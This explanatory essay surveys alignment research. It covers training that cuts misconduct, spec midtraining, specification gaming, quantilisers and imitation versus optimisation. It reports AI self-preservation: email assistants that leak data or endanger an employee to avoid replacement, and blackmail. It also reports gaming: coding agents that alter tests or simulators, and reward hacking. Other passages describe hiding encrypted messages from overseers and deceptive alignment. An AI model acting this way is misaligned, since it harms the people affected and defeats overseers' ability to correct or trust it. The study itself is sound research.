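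Their main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios that each offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly and trained it on them with supervised fine-tuning. Although every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test, misconduct fell only to 15%.

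They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The model still took the right action in every example, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of the choice, whereas in earlier responses it had often ignored the unethical option. Training on these examples cut misconduct to about 3%.

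| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right action in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Right action with ethical reasoning, in scenarios like the test | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in those examples the model only gives advice and takes no action. A person asks the model what to do when they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Training on this advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about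 a twenty-eighth of the text. Without the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%.

Of the models compared, the one trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without solving it.

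The reasons are a plausible cause of the improvement, but the examples with reasons differed in other ways. The extra instructions asked for openness and deference to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanations. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

The reasons are also still part of the examples. The model learns to reproduce explanations just as it learns to reproduce actions, and the explanations were in its visible replies, not in any hidden reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues pointed out that giving a good justification doesn't prove that the justification led to the choice. Here, though, the researchers counted actions, which did change. They got similar results when they used the same prompts with reinforcement learning and suitable rewards, so the content of the training may matter more than whether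 the model learns by copying examples or from rewards.

### Values from a written constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it has read about AI, much of it science fiction. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

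A language model wrote the stories, many of which were about ordinary difficult conversations. Unlike a record of a character's actions, a story can include the reasons for them. In the largest experiment, training on the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning but was incomplete, partly because the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

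This approach doesn't fit fully into either family. People at the company choose the values and write them down, and a language model turns them into documents and examples. Because nobody infers the values from people's choices, there is no need to separate a person's values from their mistakes. Human data still matters, since the model's understanding of words like "honest" and "fair" comes from human writing. But a well-trained model would also reproduce any omissions in the written values. If the robot's constitution mentioned the garden's flowers but not its concrete, the robot would need some understanding of why people protect flowers in order to keep off the concrete.

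The tests also have limits. Anthropic designed both the training and most of the tests, and the three kinds of scenario it used can't represent every way an AI system might do harm. Most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say the methods don't replace good rewards, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

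### Two lessons from the same cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether documents can determine which value a model learns from examples. A *model spec* is a document, such as Anthropic's constitution, that describes how a model should behave. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning.

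Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on identical conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before fine-tuning, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these tendencies less strongly.

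This is the identifiability problem again. The cheese conversations fit several values, and more conversations of the same kind would not have distinguished between them. The documents supplied the missing assumption, much as the starting probabilities do in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Whoever writes the documents can therefore steer how a model generalises from ambiguous examples, but no one could tell from the cheese data if the writers had picked the wrong explanation.

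The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, in which they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two larger models as company email assistants that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by leaking data or endangering an employee.

| Training | Misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct by Qwen3-32B |
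|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations that include step-by-step reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. The conversations were short exchanges without tools, so the test was quite different in form. But the spec discussed the same temptation that the test presented, so the result is weaker evidence about dilemmas the spec does not discuss.

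The advantage can also disappear with enough examples. Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents the same. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually did as well without the documents as with them, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about 10 in this case. With misconduct this low, only a harder test could show whether some difference remained.

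Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind each rule or more detailed sub-rules, keeping the two longer specs the same length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. The result gives some support to teaching reasons, though detailed rules also worked fairly well.

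### Where the effect fades

Other developers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment with a model similar to the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well, another on the same number about AI systems choosing to behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

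On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On conversations less closely related to them, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the bad documents produced better behaviour than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that training on accounts of failures may help a model learn to avoid them later, but has no firm explanation.

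Differences between the experiments could explain why their results differ. Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without fine-tuning on good conduct, and OpenAI left out such fine-tuning to isolate the documents' effect. OpenAI's documents also came from a different dataset and described fictional choices, whereas those used by Li and colleagues explained a spec. OpenAI's result is still evidence against expecting a model to behave well simply because it was trained on documents about well-behaved machines.

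An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the model's behaviour on four tests that differed from the training. In one, the model acted as a therapist and had to avoid endorsing a client's delusions. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but it took the team weeks to get working, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. Some versions could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, which is the gap between knowing a value and acting on it that Soares warned about.

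To teach Gemini to seek guidance when a request was unclear, the team included example conversations in which it asked for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". If nearly every example pairs a suitable situation with the same response, a model can do well in training by always giving that response. The team began searching whole datasets for overused patterns, because nobody could spot them by checking one conversation at a time.

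A small independent study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found that the effect of training on documents can also wear off. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B to be compassionate towards animals, using either documents or questions with answers. On a 26-question test graded by another model, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference.

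The comparison was uneven because the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. In the documents, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also consistently linked kindness to animals with better results, such as greater efficiency, to make compassion seem part of competent work. But a model that learned compassion as a route to efficiency might abandon it when cruelty was more efficient, and testing for this would require cases where it is.

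### Rewarding good conduct in one field

In Jagadeesh and colleagues' main experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded good conduct in 12 domains. In a stricter version, the rewarded conversations were all about health and again made up 5% of the data. The resulting model did better than the usual one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of these gains were statistically significant. On impossible programming tasks, which can be passed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

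To test whether the conversations alone had caused such improvements, the researchers reused the 12-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. None of ten selected tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. The improvements therefore depended on what the reward favoured, and training on difficult situations was not enough by itself.

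The drawback was that the model trained on all 12 domains refused more often. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions both models had answered.

This training also seemed to protect the model's general conduct from the effects of bad examples. When the researchers taught the model to give bad medical advice, its scores on the three tests of general conduct fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, much less than the falls described earlier. But the comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so some of the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

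The test situations may also have been less new than they seem. A coding test and a medical conversation look different, but both may reward the habit of not deceiving people. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and think it may be why the training works. If so, a value learned in one field can carry over to others that call for the same trait, but the results are weaker evidence about situations that call for a trait the training did not reward.

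### Predicting what else will change

Training a model on one value often changes how it treats other values. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic also became more sycophantic and made more errors. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects before training.

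They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate versions of four language models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with direct preference optimisation. Each version then faced scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Let *a* be how well the original model follows value *v*₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ how well it follows *v*₂ after training on *v*₁. The side effect is

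$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[6pt] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for acting honestly. If training it on empathy raises the score to 0.7, *G* is 0.25, because the score has risen by a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and the maximum of 1. If the score falls to 0.45, *G* is −0.25, because the score has dropped by a quarter.

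The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the side effect of training on one value on the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues made better forecasts by measuring how the model's internal activity differed between replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it. If these differences were similar for two values, training on one tended to strengthen the other. This method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for any forecast that assumes *v*₁ affects *v*₂ as much as *v*₂ affects *v*₁.

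The same measure gave some indication of whether a model would return to its values after a reply that violated them. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or carried on in the same way. Models tended to return to their values more when those values had similar internal patterns, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions again made no significant difference.

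A language model judged the actions in these scenarios. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the forecasts may work differently on larger ones. Even so, the weak result for descriptions is a problem for anyone writing a constitution. Two values may seem compatible when written down but conflict in the trained model, and for now the most reliable way to find out is to train the model and test it.

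## What happens when the machine is more capable than its teachers

A robot that can only walk has two ways past the flower bed. A more capable robot might also hire a digger or persuade the neighbour to sell the garden. These abilities change little if the robot copies the person it learned from, who never hired a digger. But if it optimises a score inferred from that person's walks, each new ability gives it more plans to consider, and some may score well for reasons nobody had in mind.

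*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores the actions themselves. Training by imitation is deontological in this sense. A consequentialist objective lets people reward a machine for curing cancer when they don't know how to cure it. But because they don't know how, they also can't foresee what the machine will do to find a cure.

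### Scores that leave something out

If a machine's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, as Russell (2014) noted in *Of myths and moonshine*. The result may be very bad if people care about any of the variables the objective leaves out.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this point into a model. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

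Suppose that no amount can fall below zero. The system might then take this path:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True value if the four add up | True value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 175 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| Maximum score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

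Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the four amounts to get the true value. It rises at first, then falls, and in the last step the system gives up 1.9 points of it to gain 0.1 points of score. They prove that if such a system settles in a final state, everything the score omits will be at its lowest possible level. If something omitted were above that level, the system could still give up a little more of it to gain a little more of something the score counts. The lower that level can go, the worse the outcome, and under fairly general conditions there is no limit to how bad it can get.

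In the last column, the four things can't make up for one another, so losing two of them destroys all the value, although the system and its score are the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his essay *Value is Fragile* that several human values are like this. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has.

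Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be so disastrous, and he admits that a full defence would need most of his earlier writing. His examples make it plausible that some would be, but they don't show that a value learner would make those particular omissions. Human data contains plenty of evidence that people get bored, for example. The danger is greater for values that people rarely have to act on or mention.

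It isn't obvious that variables omitted from the objective usually go to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this doubt for objectives that only require variables to take plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the machine knows its environment perfectly. A robot that might sink into soft soil could keep off the flower bed, but it would do so to protect its score rather than the flowers, so it will cross once it learns that the ground is firm.

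Soares argues that if designers forbid each bad plan as they think of it, the system will move on to the nearest plan still allowed. If it maximises signs of happiness and can't build smiling puppets, it may drug people, and if it can't use drugs, it may stimulate their brains directly. Even a weak optimiser can find plans that nobody thought to forbid. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported that an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillating circuit had turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby machines.

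### How much people would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent loosens the limits to prevent shutdowns, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that took random actions would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

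They proved a lower bound on the information about people's true reward *r*\* that a score *r̂* must contain if maximising it is to be safe. In simplified notation,

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\epsilon\big)$$

*V*† is the lowest acceptable average value, and ε is slightly above the value people would get from a machine that maximised an arbitrary score. The divergence *d* compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability *V*† and one with probability ε. *p* is the highest chance a capable machine has of bringing about any single outcome. Roughly, the bound multiplies the information needed to pick out one safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes people would have to list before one proved achievable. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that each outcome would take terabytes to specify and that people would have to list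 millions or billions of outcomes.

Other numbers give a smaller bound. If *V*† is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, about as much as the text of a short novel. More might be needed, since this is only a lower bound, but the argument that safe scores are impractical depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to a machine that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that the bound would stay large. Real values are more connected than that, since someone who minds trampled tulips will probably mind a broken window too.

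### When the machine's picture of the world changes

Even a complete score can fail if its terms stop referring to the right things. In Soares's diamond example, a machine rates outcomes by their carbon atoms. Once its physics describes matter as protons, neutrons and electrons, it can't find any carbon atoms, so it gives the same rating to every outcome the new physics allows. The machine still gives a tiny probability to the old physics, and this determines everything it does because only outcomes under the old physics differ in rating. It might spend all its effort looking for indivisible carbon atoms that don't exist.

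People could handle the change because they would recognise a nucleus with six protons as carbon. The ontology identification problem, which de Blanc introduced in 2011, is how to make a machine's score still apply in the same way when its model changes. Soares suggests that the machine could work out what the labels describe using the same method it uses to build a model from its observations, and do so again whenever the model improves. He thinks this needs new ideas, particularly about models that describe the world at several levels at once, as people do when they think about both atoms and tables.

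A modern language model can explain how carbon relates to protons, so it already has the knowledge that Soares's machine lacks. The remaining difficulty is making the score use that knowledge. An imitator has a milder version of the problem because, although it must still recognise situations after its model of the world changes, it has no score that could lead it to search for imaginary atoms.

A related difficulty is that a machine scored on observations could fake them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a machine that is meant to put a sandwich in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person check the result. It could instead print a picture of a sandwich, put a rock on the scale and trick the person. Predicting what the camera would see from another angle could distinguish the two outcomes, but not if the machine had replaced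 all its sensor readings with a simulation of a room containing a sandwich.

### Staying unsure

A value learner can treat its inferred score as provisional. In assistance games, a machine that is uncertain about people's goals has a reason to ask and defer to them. People can also correct its score as they see the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if people choose a new incomplete score at regular intervals, based on the current state of the world, the machine can keep producing value for them. The designers of the recommendation service might stop at the second row of the table and include well-being in the next score.

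This reply assumes that people can see what is going wrong and step in before the damage is permanent. A more capable machine would get from the second row to the fourth faster, so people would have to check more often.

It also assumes that the machine is considering the right possibilities. Taylor and colleagues describe "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a machine keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and asks a person whenever they conflict. Suppose a robot's two hypotheses are that the walker cares about living flowers and that the walker cares about anything red. It will ask about a bed of white tulips but not about wet concrete, because neither hypothesis gives it a reason to keep off the concrete. The method guarantees good behaviour only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and when Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets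 of hypotheses.

### Why an imitator might be safer

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A machine that did both would be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. Greater ability therefore makes an imitator safer in this respect, but makes a machine that optimises an incomplete score more dangerous.

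Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that a machine must be able to plan in order to predict people who are making plans, so it must contain a planner, and that this planner might find that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator only has to plan as people do, competently but a bit lazily, so it doesn't need a planner that would use all the resources within reach. They add that a planner doesn't carry out its own plans. It takes a goal, some possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to get computers built by sending emails has no effect until something sends the emails, and the imitator uses the planner only to help predict what a person would do.

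In an older version of Yudkowsky's argument, the dangerous part of the imitator is the part that directs its attention, which takes over the world to get more resources for making accurate predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model limited to that computation explains all the part's past experience and is simpler than a model in which its choices also affect the Earth, so the part would have no reason to try to take over.

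The argument from deceptive alignment is based on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose training happens to produce a network containing an agent with a goal of its own. The agent works out that it is in training and that training would change it if it imitated people poorly. It therefore imitates people perfectly until its developers deploy it, and then pursues its goal.

Cohen and Hutter make two objections. First, prediction doesn't require the agent to believe that it will still exist after the next training step, so a network with such beliefs is more complicated than the argument suggests. Second, the agent contributes nothing during training. Another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the agent only approves the answer every time, which they say takes no intelligence. Training would tend to repurpose the agent's part of the network for something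 more useful.

Hubinger maintains that the 2019 paper applies to every kind of training, including imitation, while Cohen and Hutter think its examples concern only reinforcement learning. Another disagreement is about simplicity. According to the deceptive alignment argument, an agent would naturally come to believe that it is a program running on Earth, since this is true. Cohen and Hutter think that such beliefs need extra machinery, which training would not select for. They have a similar disagreement with Paul Christiano, which further conversations did not settle. Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter concede that their point about the idle agent is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

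The main argument is convincing for a machine that imitates people accurately. It is weaker for a machine in circumstances no person has been in, such as running as a million copies at once, because there is no human conduct for the machine to imitate.

### What a faithful copy can't do

Even if an imitator would not cause human extinction, it may still do harm. Plenty of people lie, cheat and bully, and an accurate copy of them will too. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't rule this out. A copy of a fraudster could work around the clock and defraud many more people than the original.

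A machine that faithfully imitates people is also limited to roughly what those people can do. It may work faster and without rest, but it has no examples of how to cure a disease that nobody can cure. Taylor and colleagues doubt that imitation will even reach the level of human experts on difficult tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a machine might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

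The quality of a copy may also depend on whatever judges it. For example, if the classifier in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) can assess grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical nonsense.

### Quantilisers

Some designs aim for a middle way between copying and optimising. A *satisficer* stops once it finds a plan that is good enough, but this doesn't exclude extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine that must find a plan with a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

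Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser starts with a distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one, ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top share *q* of that distribution. Suppose a careful walker takes the pavement (6 minutes) on 50% of trips, a garden path (5 minutes) on 40%, the edge of the flower bed (4 minutes) on 9% and a route straight through the flowers (2 minutes, with 10 points of damage) on 1%. The robot's score counts only minutes.

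| Robot | Trips through the flowers | Average minutes | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the walker (*q* = 1) | 1% | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.5 | 2% | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | 10% | 3.8 | 1 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.01 | 100% | 2.0 | 10 |

A quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as people do. Its average damage is therefore at most 1/*q* times theirs, or 10 times when *q* is 0.1, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in announcing Taylor's work. A maximiser will take a one-minute route through the neighbour's greenhouse even if the walker never does, but a quantiliser won't. A quantiliser is also unlikely to build a maximiser to do its work if people hardly ever build one.

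The guarantee is weaker for a series of choices. If a robot quantilises each of ten steps separately with *q* at 0.1, it could follow a disastrous sequence up to ten billion times as often as people do. MIRI reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on the starting distribution. In the example, the robot with *q* at 0.01 tramples the flowers on every trip because the walker did so once in a hundred.

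Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the score. It holds if there is a limit to how much the score can undervalue an action. If only overvaluation is limited, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

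Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Machines that maximised these scores did badly in all three. For example, one that was meant to walk was scored on leaning forward, and it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in every task, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the walking task, with *q* at 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because the networks only approximated true quantilisers.

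### Acting on approval

Christiano's *approval-directed agents*, which Taylor and colleagues describe, take whatever action a trusted person would rate highest after having time to consider it. Because the person rates the action itself, the machine doesn't search for its own route to a distant outcome, but it can still propose actions the person wouldn't have thought of. An approval-directed robot could suggest laying a plank over the flower bed, and the walker could recognise this as a good idea.

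A machine trained on an overseer's judgments can do better than the overseer only where the overseer can judge what it does. This may be a serious limit even when the overseer is more intelligent than the machine. Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine that writes novels and disguises passages copied from other books. The copying may be much easier to do than to detect. They also describe a machine that draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the finest details of each picture. An overseer without the key can't tell the message from random noise, however intelligent it is.

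Christiano suggested that the machine should produce a report with each action to help the overseer judge it. If the machine wrote a novel, for example, the report could list the books the novel borrows from. Developers would reward the machine for informative reports even when these lower the action's rating. Nobody knows what a report would have to contain to expose kinds of misconduct that the overseer hasn't thought of.

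### Models that begin as imitators

The frontier models of 2026 combine imitation and optimisation. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only the first stage. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators, because developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

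Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, whether it comes from human ratings, a written constitution or a program that counts passed tests. They cite recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests they had to pass. But their theorems are about scores for outcomes, and many rewards in use score a reply instead. In Reflection AI's account of training Beam, for instance, judges rate clarity and tone. The theorems fit better when a model works alone on a long task and is rewarded for the result.

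Developers often keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues proved that optimising a flawed score to a limited extent can do better than not optimising. This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. But the usual penalty for drifting is looser than a quantiliser's limit. When the penalty's strength λ is 1, scoring 5 points more than another reply multiplies a reply's odds relative to it by about 150, and scoring 10 points more multiplies them by about 22,000. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 never makes a reply more than 10 times as likely as before, whatever its score.

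Reinforcement learning on practical tasks also undermines Cohen and Hutter's premise that nothing inside an imitator has ever observed its choices affecting the outside world. A coding agent changes files, runs programs and sees the results, so modelling how its actions affect the world outside the network helps it earn reward.

Both stages influence how today's models behave. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic greatly reduced misconduct by having a model imitate good advice, so examples still have a strong effect. At Reflection AI, Beam learned to exploit its reward model until the developers strengthened the reward model.
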